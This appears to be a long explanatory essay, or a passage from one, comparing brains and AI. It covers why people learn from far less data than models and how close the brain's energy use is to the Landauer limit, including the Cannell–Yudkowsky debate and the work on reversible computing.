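Zador supports part of this view. He describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts one brain over a lifetime, and the outer loop adjusts the genome over generations. The outer loop's only feedback is the number of surviving offspring. Training a network from random parameters has to do the work of both loops, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

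But evolution passes on something very different from what pretraining produces. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters occupies a terabyte, over a thousand times as much as the genome, and anyone who copies it gets every parameter. A child inherits none of its parents' synapses, and nothing the parents learned enters their genes. So evolution is more like a search for a good design for the brain's layout, its learning rules and the signals that train it. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood, but differs from them in big ways. He thinks evolution gave people a small amount of the most useful information possible.

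Engineers have already found some designs of this kind. Convolutional networks, partly inspired by the structure of the visual cortex, apply the same small detectors everywhere in an image, so a network that learns to spot an edge in one corner doesn't have to learn it again in the others.

In 2019 Zador expected language and reasoning to be a fairly small step for AI once it could match a mouse. Instead, AI acquired language and reasoning first. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it could pass the bar exam and solve open problems in mathematics but could not clear a dinner table. AI evidently doesn't need what a mouse inherits to learn language from trillions of words, but it may still need that inheritance to learn from as few words as a child hears.

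### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short description can hold a skill. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label. A second, much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, predicted the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. They built the large network by running the small one on every pair.

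The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the large one's connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one and repeated the cycle. For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one had 1,973, 322 times fewer. A newly built network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own. A network with random connections would have got 10% right, and full training gave 98%.

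On colour photographs in ten categories, networks compressed 92-fold started at 76% accuracy, not far below the 89% that full training achieved. To the researchers' surprise, they then improved only as fast as a network that had started blank and reached 76%.

Shuvaev and colleagues got mixed results when they moved networks to a new task. Starting weights built for digits slightly slowed the learning of items of clothing. Starting weights built for photographs made learning house numbers much quicker, and they helped as much as copying the whole trained network, with 92 times less information. The bottleneck helped most with a simulated cheetah that had to run. Ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving, such as sliding along on its back, while the compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted much faster, because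 the others first had to unlearn these movements.

These experiments show that a compact code can give a network useful abilities from the start, but they are weaker evidence about why people learn quickly. The greatest compression that worked well, on a video game, was about 3,500-fold, far below the brain's 600,000-fold. The method also passes learned connections back into the "genome", which biological evolution can't do. And the small networks got their knowledge from the full set of training data, so the whole process didn't use less data.

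Zador and colleagues think AI could need much less training if it began from better starting points. They list methods for growing these starting points from compact rules as a five-to-ten-year goal.

### Learning to talk without sight

If visual data explained why children need so few words, blind children should need many more. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing language input in the homes of blind and sighted children*, put blind children's average vocabulary delay at about seven and a half months, but note that blind adults are fluent.

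Grammar seems to depend even less on sight. The conference poster *The Interdependence of Vocabulary & Morphosyntax Development in Blind and Sighted Children* reports that blind and sighted children with equal vocabularies have equal grammatical skills. The review *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* also reports no significant difficulty with syntax, even in complex sentences. Pronouns are an exception, since many blind children don't use them productively until about age four and often swap "I" and "you".

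Blind people even learn the meanings of visual words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. Both groups associate blue with cold and red with hot, and the contexts in which people use colour words predict these associations. In the paper's own study, 36 blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. Sight seems to help children start using visual words, but language itself can supply much of the meaning later.

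Even the early delay may not be due to missing visual data. The review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that blind infants are slower to develop joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing, and that many studies find they start fewer interactions. They may therefore get less social help than sighted infants.

Deaf children who receive cochlear implants provide a useful contrast because they see the world before they hear speech. Campbell and colleagues matched 20 of these children with hearing children who knew the same number of words. The deaf children were almost a year older on average, but both groups had been hearing speech for about the same time (21 and 24 months). The comparison is rough because older toddlers learn faster and implants give a poorer signal than normal hearing. Still, it suggests that a year of seeing the world without language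 does little to reduce the amount of language a child needs.

People who are both deaf and blind ought to be the hardest test, but the evidence from them is limited. Helen Keller learned English from words spelled into her hand and went on to earn a degree. *See What I'm Saying*, a book about the senses, describes a deaf and blind man who follows speech by resting his hand on the speaker's face. These cases show that people can understand language through touch alone, but Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old. *The Grammatical Incorporation of Demonstratives in an Emerging Tactile Language* studied a new tactile language, but everyone in the study was fluent in American Sign Language before becoming deafblind. People born deafblind usually have some sight or hearing, and they face serious barriers to learning language, as *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities*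 explains. This evidence doesn't establish that a child could learn a first language through touch alone.

Blind children learn language successfully, but experience might still be richer than text in other ways. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight, so for some skills acting matters as well as seeing.

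Children also have teachers. Patel says junior researchers pick up a way of thinking by talking to a mentor and looking at the mentor's code, without anyone having to design a score for each step. A good explanation at the right moment can replace many examples, and counting words or bytes doesn't measure that benefit.

### What maths and programming suggest

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn some things so easily. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, but their ancestors needed good vision for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive.

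Sutskever argues that mathematics and programming, by contrast, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably and from few examples. Patel points out that AI models are already better than the average person at both, but asks whether they are better at learning. Sutskever replies that people are probably good at learning because of something more fundamental than a complicated set of inherited assumptions. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and thinks a student who did well after 100 hours would have the better career. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

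Independent evidence suggests that the brain's learning machinery is fairly general. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner and colleagues reported rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to see using that region. Zador also notes that the visual and auditory cortices are wired quite similarly.

Sutskever's argument is strong against the idea that people inherit knowledge of mathematics, but weaker against the idea that they inherit abilities that mathematics uses, such as picturing shapes or following a sequence of steps. Mathematics and programming languages are also human inventions. People chose notations that they found easy to learn and spent centuries improving how they teach them, which helps explain why these subjects suit human brains.

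Prior knowledge can also make a task that seems new much easier. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and monsters. The rules stayed the same, but people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of about 2. A standard learning program did about as well on most of the altered versions as on the original. Much of people's speed at this game therefore came from what they already knew. The experiment can't separate what they had inherited from what they had learned since birth, but either way, that part of their speed didn't come from a better learning method.

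Sutskever mentions another possible complication, that neurons may do more computation than people think. Even if they don't, the brain may do much more computation per word than a language model does in training. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a child's brain does about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of the 100 million words it hears by age 12. Google used about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per word to train PaLM, so the brain does about 600 times as much. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives ratios from 6 to 60,000, and much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with words. But Kim and colleagues found that extra computation can partly replace data in language models, and something similar could be true of brains.

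Sutskever says he has a view about which principle makes human learning better but that circumstances prevent him from discussing it, so nobody else can test it. He later clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

### A teacher built into the brain

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, suspects that the brain's advantage comes more from what it learns to do than from how it learns. He set out the idea in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI researchers usually train a network to reduce a simple loss, such as how poorly it predicts the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution built many specific losses and rewards for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood, and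 that together they act as a curriculum.

The idea would help explain how such a small genome can matter so much. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space.

Marblestone draws on Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now studies AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with little knowledge, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly fixed at birth and issues rewards. But genes can't build in reactions to things that people learn about only after birth. Evolution could produce an innate flinch at small, dark, scuttling things, but not an innate reaction to the sentence "There's a spider on your back".

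Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If thoughts about spiders tend to come just before a flinch, the predictor learns to respond to those thoughts, including ones prompted by the word "spider". An inborn reaction to a crude visual cue thus becomes attached to a learned concept. The same process might connect inborn social feelings to concepts such as "colleague".

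A computer model illustrates how this could save data. Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes work from 2012 by Shimon Ullman and colleagues. Their model started by detecting when one thing made another move. The thing causing the movement was usually a hand, so the model could use this cue to learn to recognise hands without labelled examples. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model then used hands to learn to work out where people were looking, again without labels.

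There is also some biological evidence. The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. Marblestone's explanation is that instincts need many special-purpose circuits, while the cortex mostly repeats one general design. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the song the bird is trying to copy, so the bird's brain computes its own reward.

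These findings all fit the theory, but none shows that built-in rewards are why people learn from little data. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control temperature, hormones and breathing, which could explain the variety of cells. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

The theory also overlaps with Sutskever's view that people learn well partly because they have a robust value function, an internal sense of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a simple learning program gets no signal until the game ends. Sutskever suspects that evolution built part of this sense into people through emotions. He recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man still did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks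 and made terrible financial decisions. If Sutskever is right, inherited rewards are part of what makes people better learners.

### Replay and the problem of credit

A learner can also get more from its data by reviewing it. The hippocampus can store an event after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many. During sleep, the hippocampus replays activity patterns from earlier experiences, and Zador and colleagues describe how this gradually transfers memories to the cortex. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay in resting rats, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. Neuroscientists widely agree that replay happens and helps memory, but they don't know how much it reduces the amount of experience people need.

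Engineers copied the basic idea long ago. DeepMind's Atari program stored its past moves and trained on them repeatedly, but it still needed hundreds of times as much play as a person. Engineers haven't yet combined fast and slow memory well enough for a model to keep learning from each day without damaging what it has already learned.

The brain's learning rule is much less certain. Determining which of a network's connections to change after a mistake is called the credit assignment problem. AI systems use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026) repeats the standard objection to backpropagation in the brain, which is that no central teacher sends each synapse its own precise error. Synapses seem to change according to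 local activity and a more general signal broadcast by chemicals such as dopamine.

The brain might still do something similar to backpropagation. Exact backpropagation sends error signals back through connections that match the forward ones, which seems unlikely in real neurons. But in 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that artificial networks can learn even if the backward connections are random. Marblestone thinks the brain may use a crude version of backpropagation across a few layers, but he told Patel that no one knows.

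If the brain doesn't use backpropagation, its learning rule could just as easily be worse as better, because neurons can't do the exact calculation that backpropagation requires. When Sergey Bartunov and colleagues compared several biologically inspired rules with backpropagation in 2018, the biological rules did much worse on large sets of images. A better biological rule may exist that nobody has found yet, but so far other parts of the brain's design offer clearer ways to learn from less data.

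### How to tell the explanations apart

| Possible main reason people need less data | What would support it | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited knowledge | People lose most of their advantage on tasks unlike anything their ancestors faced, even when they can't use what they learned in life | A similar head start, which engineers could find once and copy into every model |
| Richer experience | A model with a child's senses, actions and lessons needs far fewer words | A body or a good simulation, and teachers |
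| Built-in training signals | An ordinary network needs far less data when brain-like rewards train it | The right signals in the right order |
| A better learning rule | A network with the rule beats backpropagation with the same starting point, data and computation | The rule, which might be short |
| More computation per example | The gap closes when ordinary methods do more computation on the same data | More computing power, and ways to avoid overfitting |

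Nobody has run most of these tests at the scale of a childhood. Experiments on people are especially hard to interpret because researchers can't remove a child's evolved instincts or earlier experience.

The genome limits how complicated the answer can be, because whatever evolution contributed to human learning fits into less than a gigabyte, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. Those instructions also need a cell to read them and an environment for the child to grow up in, but the brain is still good evidence that a short description of a very sample-efficient learner exists. That description may not be easy to find, and it may consist of many useful tricks instead of one elegant algorithm.

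AI may not need to learn from as little data as people do, because a machine can make up for learning slowly by pooling the experience of many copies. Zador and colleagues note that companies already do this with self-driving cars. Kokotajlo sketched, but didn't accept, the opposing argument that jobs such as running a company or leading an army provide few examples, and a slow learner would make serious mistakes while the world changed around it.

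## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing?

Chips now use about as little energy as a brain for some kinds of work, but comparing the two can't show the minimum energy that work requires. Physics sets a minimum for erasing information, a step that almost every computer relies on. Some writers have used that minimum to argue that the brain wastes nearly all its energy, and others to argue that it wastes hardly any.

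### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

A bit records which of two states something is in. For example, a single molecule in a box with a partition down the middle can store a bit, where left means 0 and right means 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0, so the molecule has to end up on the left whichever side it started on.

The basic laws of physics never turn two different situations into exactly the same one. If the box loses all trace of where the molecule started, that difference must remain in the surroundings, as slightly more disordered motion. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and total entropy never falls. So when erasure halves the number of states open to the box, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the box loses.

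Temperature determines how much energy that takes. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the price of erasing one bit in 1961:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 (about 0.69) reflects the halving. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the Landauer limit is

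1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A 20-watt brain could therefore perform at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, erasures a second. Cold weather doesn't raise that number, because the brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull, which stay warm.

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit with a microscopic glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions. They forced the bead into one position and measured the heat released. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat came to the limit.

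Only operations that lose information have this minimum energy requirement. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) points out that swapping two bits has no such minimum, because a second swap restores the original. But a computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer turns 16 bits into 8, so it must use at least the minimum energy for erasing eight bits.

### What does one synaptic signal compute?

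Between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for 7 million to 70 million bit erasures per signal. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) similarly calculates that a single spike uses enough energy for 7.8 billion erasures.

These ratios would measure waste only if a synaptic signal did nothing more than erase one bit. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a 2023 forum post, explains why it is hard to tell what a signal does. A machine's FLOP/s rating is the number of correct answers it can deliver each second, but synaptic signals are internal events that somehow add up to thinking, so counting them doesn't measure how much computing the brain delivers.

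The brain can look close to the physical limit under a generous assumption about how much it computes. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, the source of the claim that the brain is 79% efficient, assumes that it performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A related paper, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), shows the calculation. It counts 128 bit erasures per operation, which gives a minimum power of 2.37 watts, or 79% of the roughly 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication.

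The FLOP/s figure comes from simulations of small clusters of neurons and is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range. With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.4 milliwatts, and the brain uses about 8,000 times that. Nearly all of the brain's apparent efficiency therefore comes from the high FLOP/s estimate.

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reaches an estimate close to the limit in a similar way. If each synapse did work equivalent to solving the full Hodgkin–Huxley equations, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses would perform 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At the limit, twenty watts would then be enough for only about six bit erasures per FLOP, fewer than ordinary arithmetic needs.

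Measuring the information that neurons transmit avoids having to guess the brain's FLOP/s. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 100,000 *kT*, or roughly 140,000 times the Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit for the blowfly visual system, which is about 17 million times the limit. Both figures cover only signalling, but a synapse may also do useful computation on the signals it receives.

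### Yudkowsky and Cannell

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain uses roughly half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for its computation at body temperature. He gave no calculation, but explained that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He contrasted this with the enzyme ATP synthase, which may be close to 100% efficient. Evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine that enzyme, and much less time to refine general intelligence.

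Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience extensively, had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He argued that the need for reliability, precision and wiring keeps a working computer well above Landauer's figure.

A computer uses an energy barrier to keep a bit from changing, but random thermal motion sometimes flips the bit. The chance of this is roughly *e* to the power −*E*/*kT*, where *E* is the height of the barrier. If *E* is only the Landauer limit, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. A barrier of 1 electronvolt, about 55 times the limit at room temperature, reduces the chance to around one in 10¹⁷.

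Cannell also thinks that a synapse does far more than a switch, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the synapse's own strength. The multiplication is analogue, with the number of charged particles representing the size of the signal. That number varies randomly by roughly its square root, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes something like 100,000 particles. Cannell estimates that this would require 0.1 to 1 watt across the whole brain.

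This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits of precision. Each bit fewer cuts the number of particles a synapse needs about fourfold, so at 5 bits, which is close to the measured precision, the minimum would be about 64 times lower. Cannell replies that learning needs more precision than using what one has learned, and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

Last, he estimates the energy used by wiring. He treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must use energy to pass a bit to the next tile. For the brain's wiring, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Adding the synapses gives 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts he assumes the brain uses. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

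In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell used this analysis to attack Yudkowsky's figure, saying that Yudkowsky didn't seem to understand how the Landauer limit works. The reply came on 24 April 2023 from a forum user with the pen name DaemonicSigil. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers all three of Cannell's points:

- A reliable bit needs a high barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, much as a compressed spring returns energy when released. Only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat.
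- A computer can multiply digitally instead. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so discarding both takes about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with some 6,000 for Cannell's analogue method.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

The reply is right about the physics. But an ordinary digital multiplier erases bits at hundreds of points during a multiplication, so reaching 0.3 electronvolts would take a very different kind of circuit. No existing chip recovers nearly all the energy in its bits.

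Cannell replied in the comments that he had always meant only "conventional non-exotic irreversible computers", which people know how to build and which he considers the brain to be. He agreed that he should state this restriction every time. The 2022 essay mentioned it near the start, but the conclusion about energy referred to "fundamental" limits, and that wording contributed to the misunderstanding.

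The clarification doesn't entirely settle Cannell's dispute with Yudkowsky, because Cannell thinks Yudkowsky was also talking about conventional computers. They argued about it under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky pointed out that about 10,000 molecules carry each signal across a synapse and that thousands of ions then flow through the next cell's membrane, all irreversibly. He asked how this could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell said that a synapse has to store its strength, multiply by it and adjust it, and that doing this precisely takes many particles. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained the 10,000-fold redundancy.

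| What one synaptic signal is worth | Least power for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second | How far 20 watts exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.3 to 3 millionths of a watt | 7 million to 70 million times |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding only those numbers | 5 to 50 millionths of a watt | 400,000 to 4 million times |
| An 8-bit analogue multiplication, with conventional wiring (Cannell) | 0.2 to 2 watts | 10 to 100 times |

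Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the second row, so it is a reasonable estimate of the brain's distance from the physical limits. Cannell's much smaller figure accounts for the energy that a particular way of building computers requires. It could be correct for computers built that way without showing much about what is physically possible.

### The prize, and the trouble with wires

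Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't assess it himself, offered the $250 prize in April 2023. He promised to reward entries that advanced the technical argument, whichever side they supported. The contest drew more than a hundred comments, and some of the best were about wiring.

Byrnes, a physicist, rejected the picture of a wire as a row of tiles. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* considers a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. When the voltage at one end rises, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. No part of the wire holds an old bit that the next part has to overwrite, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply. Another entrant, spxtr, gave the example of a real coaxial cable that would lose less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum.

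Byrnes thinks wires on chips waste energy because they run at the same voltage as transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Designers use one voltage for both because it is much simpler. The energy a wire uses rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about (500 ÷ 0.7)², or half a million, times as much energy as necessary.

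Engineers have proposed ways to close that gap, such as tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor or mechanical switches that respond to much lower voltages. Byrnes says some have worked in the laboratory, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. He and Cannell therefore roughly agree about how much energy today's wires use but disagree about whether physics requires that much.

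In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had pressed both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas but was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman, so his verdict counts for less than the arguments. On wiring, Byrnes's argument is more convincing because it uses the standard equations for designing circuits.

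### What physicists told Carlsmith

Carlsmith asked physicists about the same limit in 2020, when he was using it to estimate an upper bound on the brain's FLOP/s. Riedel told him that the brain's computation was very unlikely to come near it. The nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. Riedel also mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Engineers have come close to the limit only with very specialised devices, and Riedel thought it reasonable to guess that evolution had not solved such a hard problem either.

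In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, described his finding that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, compute using only about a hundred times the minimum energy required. He expected neurons to be much less efficient because they use such complicated machinery to send a single bit, but he said he didn't know. He added that scientists still understand too little about how the brain computes to state the question of its efficiency precisely.

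Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University, was the most dismissive of using the limit to estimate the brain's computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he compared it to using the world's population to estimate the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He noted that neurons make their signals large enough to stand out from noise and that their chemicals spread by diffusion, both of which unavoidably produce waste heat.

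These three informal judgements came from conversations rather than calculations, and all concerned the fundamental limit. They support Yudkowsky's view of that limit but don't contradict Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit would not apply to a computer that never erased information. Ordinary logic gates erase it constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, one such gate outputs the first bit unchanged and a second bit that shows whether the two inputs differed.

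A long calculation done this way fills the memory with leftover results. Wolpert thinks this defeats the purpose, because reusing the computer means erasing them. But Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way around most of the problem. The computer copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to blank without erasing it. Riedel says this can make a computation two or three times slower at worst.

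The old input and answer must still be erased eventually. Riedel thinks they are usually small compared with the intermediate results, which seems right for a long calculation. This is less clear for a brain, which has to reduce a constant stream of sights and sounds to a few decisions.

Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine with a supply of blank memory could record any amount of information while giving off almost no heat. Blanking the memory uses energy, though, and a fair measure of efficiency includes that energy. If a machine has to keep reusing its memory, the Landauer limit applies to whatever it learns and later overwrites.

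Reversible logic also saves energy only if the hardware changes voltages gradually. An ordinary chip connects a wire suddenly to its full voltage, which wastes energy as heat. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and recover much of the energy afterwards. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, says that halving their speed roughly halves the energy per operation. These circuits also need extra wires and outputs, and are best suited to repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy.

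Several groups have built small examples. In 2014 Naoki Takeuchi and colleagues in Japan demonstrated a reversible gate made from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University reported a 4-bit superconducting microprocessor whose circuits were adiabatic but whose logic was not fully reversible. They estimated that such circuits would use about 80 times less energy than advanced silicon, even counting refrigeration. In 2025 the company Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that recovered some of its switching energy.

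Refrigerating a computer can't get its total energy use below the room-temperature Landauer limit, because the refrigerator uses energy too. The minimum heat from erasing a bit at 4 kelvins is about 1/75 of the minimum at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump that heat into a warm room. Superconductors help because they waste very little energy beyond the limit.

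Much of the recent work on reversible computing is still at the design stage. *RENESIS* converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones in software, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes a way to do the same for existing chips, though this would probably make them larger. This work is still far from producing a processor that could run a language model.

### Three ceilings

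How close the brain is to the limit depends on whether we mean the limit set by fundamental physics, by foreseeable engineering or by what living cells can build.

The brain is far less energy-efficient than fundamental physics allows. If a synaptic signal is equivalent to one 8-bit multiplication, the brain uses at least several hundred thousand times the minimum energy, and reversible computing has no fixed minimum per operation. The brain would be close to the limit only if it did vastly more computation than most estimates suggest. Even then, the limit would apply to the brain's way of doing a task, and a better method might need fewer bit erasures.

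Foreseeable engineering falls far short of the physical limit, and nobody knows exactly how far. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one transistor switching at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, several thousand times the Landauer limit. A useful operation takes many switches and a lot of data movement, so Wolpert put whole silicon computers at 10 million to 100 million times the limit. Nvidia's B300 performs roughly 11 trillion low-precision operations per joule, so each operation uses about 30 million times the limit. The brain uses 7 million to 70 million times the limit per synaptic signal, so by this rough measure the brain and the chip are about equally far from it.

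Cannell expected conventional chips to improve by only another factor of 10 to 100. He may be right if designers keep using the same voltage for wires and transistors. Low-voltage wiring or adiabatic circuits could allow much larger gains, but nobody has yet made either work at scale.

Of the physical limits on computing, the brain is probably closest to the limit on what cells can build. Cells have to make computers from proteins, membranes and salty water, at body temperature, and keep them alive while they run. *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* (Laughlin, 2013) describes neurons as "feeble" devices whose low energy density limits how fast and how cleanly they can signal. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) also stresses that fluctuations inside neurons limit the information they can encode.

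Within those constraints, evolution seems to have saved energy wherever it could. Spikes in the cortex waste little sodium, for example, and the hungry mice saved energy only by seeing less precisely. These findings concern particular parts of the system, so they don't rule out a more efficient collection of cells. But they suggest that large savings would require materials that cells cannot make, such as metal wires or superconductors.

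## Does the brain limit how far machines can go?

Engineers can use materials that cells can't make, so machines aren't limited to the brain's energy efficiency. The founders of Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab started in late 2025 to find ways of training AI on far less data, think machines can surpass the brain in other ways too. They call the brain "the floor, not the ceiling" for AI, according to TechCrunch's *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'*.

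The venture capital firm Sequoia backed the lab Flapping Airplanes because it thinks a lack of data now limits AI more than a lack of computing power, as Cahn explains in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, although it had no product.

The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the lab's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The lab aims for a 1,000-fold improvement, which by its own estimate would leave models 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than people. The brain is good evidence that this goal is possible, but achieving it wouldn't show whether a machine can learn from less data than a person needs.

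The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not how far machines could surpass it. The case that they could needs separate evidence on speed, size and learning, and that evidence is much better for speed and size than for learning.

### Speed

A chip's parts are about ten million times faster than neurons, but an AI running on a chip needs billions of operations to produce each token, so it doesn't think ten million times faster than a person.

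Comparing word output gives a more realistic figure. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, or roughly 4.4 tokens a second, since a token is usually about three-quarters of an English word. In 2024 the chip company Cerebras reported running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at about 2,100 tokens a second, nearly 500 times as fast. That model was much less capable than an expert, and larger models usually run more slowly, but it shows that machines can produce fluent language far faster than people do.

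*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information human behaviour carries in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube give similar rates, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. By the same measure, Llama produced about 8,000 bits a second, counting each token as about four characters.

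The senses take in far more. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits a second in total. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of input to behaviour at about 100 million, which Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science" in an interview with The Transmitter. Some of the gap arises because the retina compresses the image before sending it on. If each eye sends the brain 10 million bits a second, as measurements from guinea pigs suggest, the ratio falls to about two million.

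The rate of 10 bits a second counts only differences that matter to the task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force adds nothing to the rate (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". A separate estimate in *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness at 100 bits a second or less.

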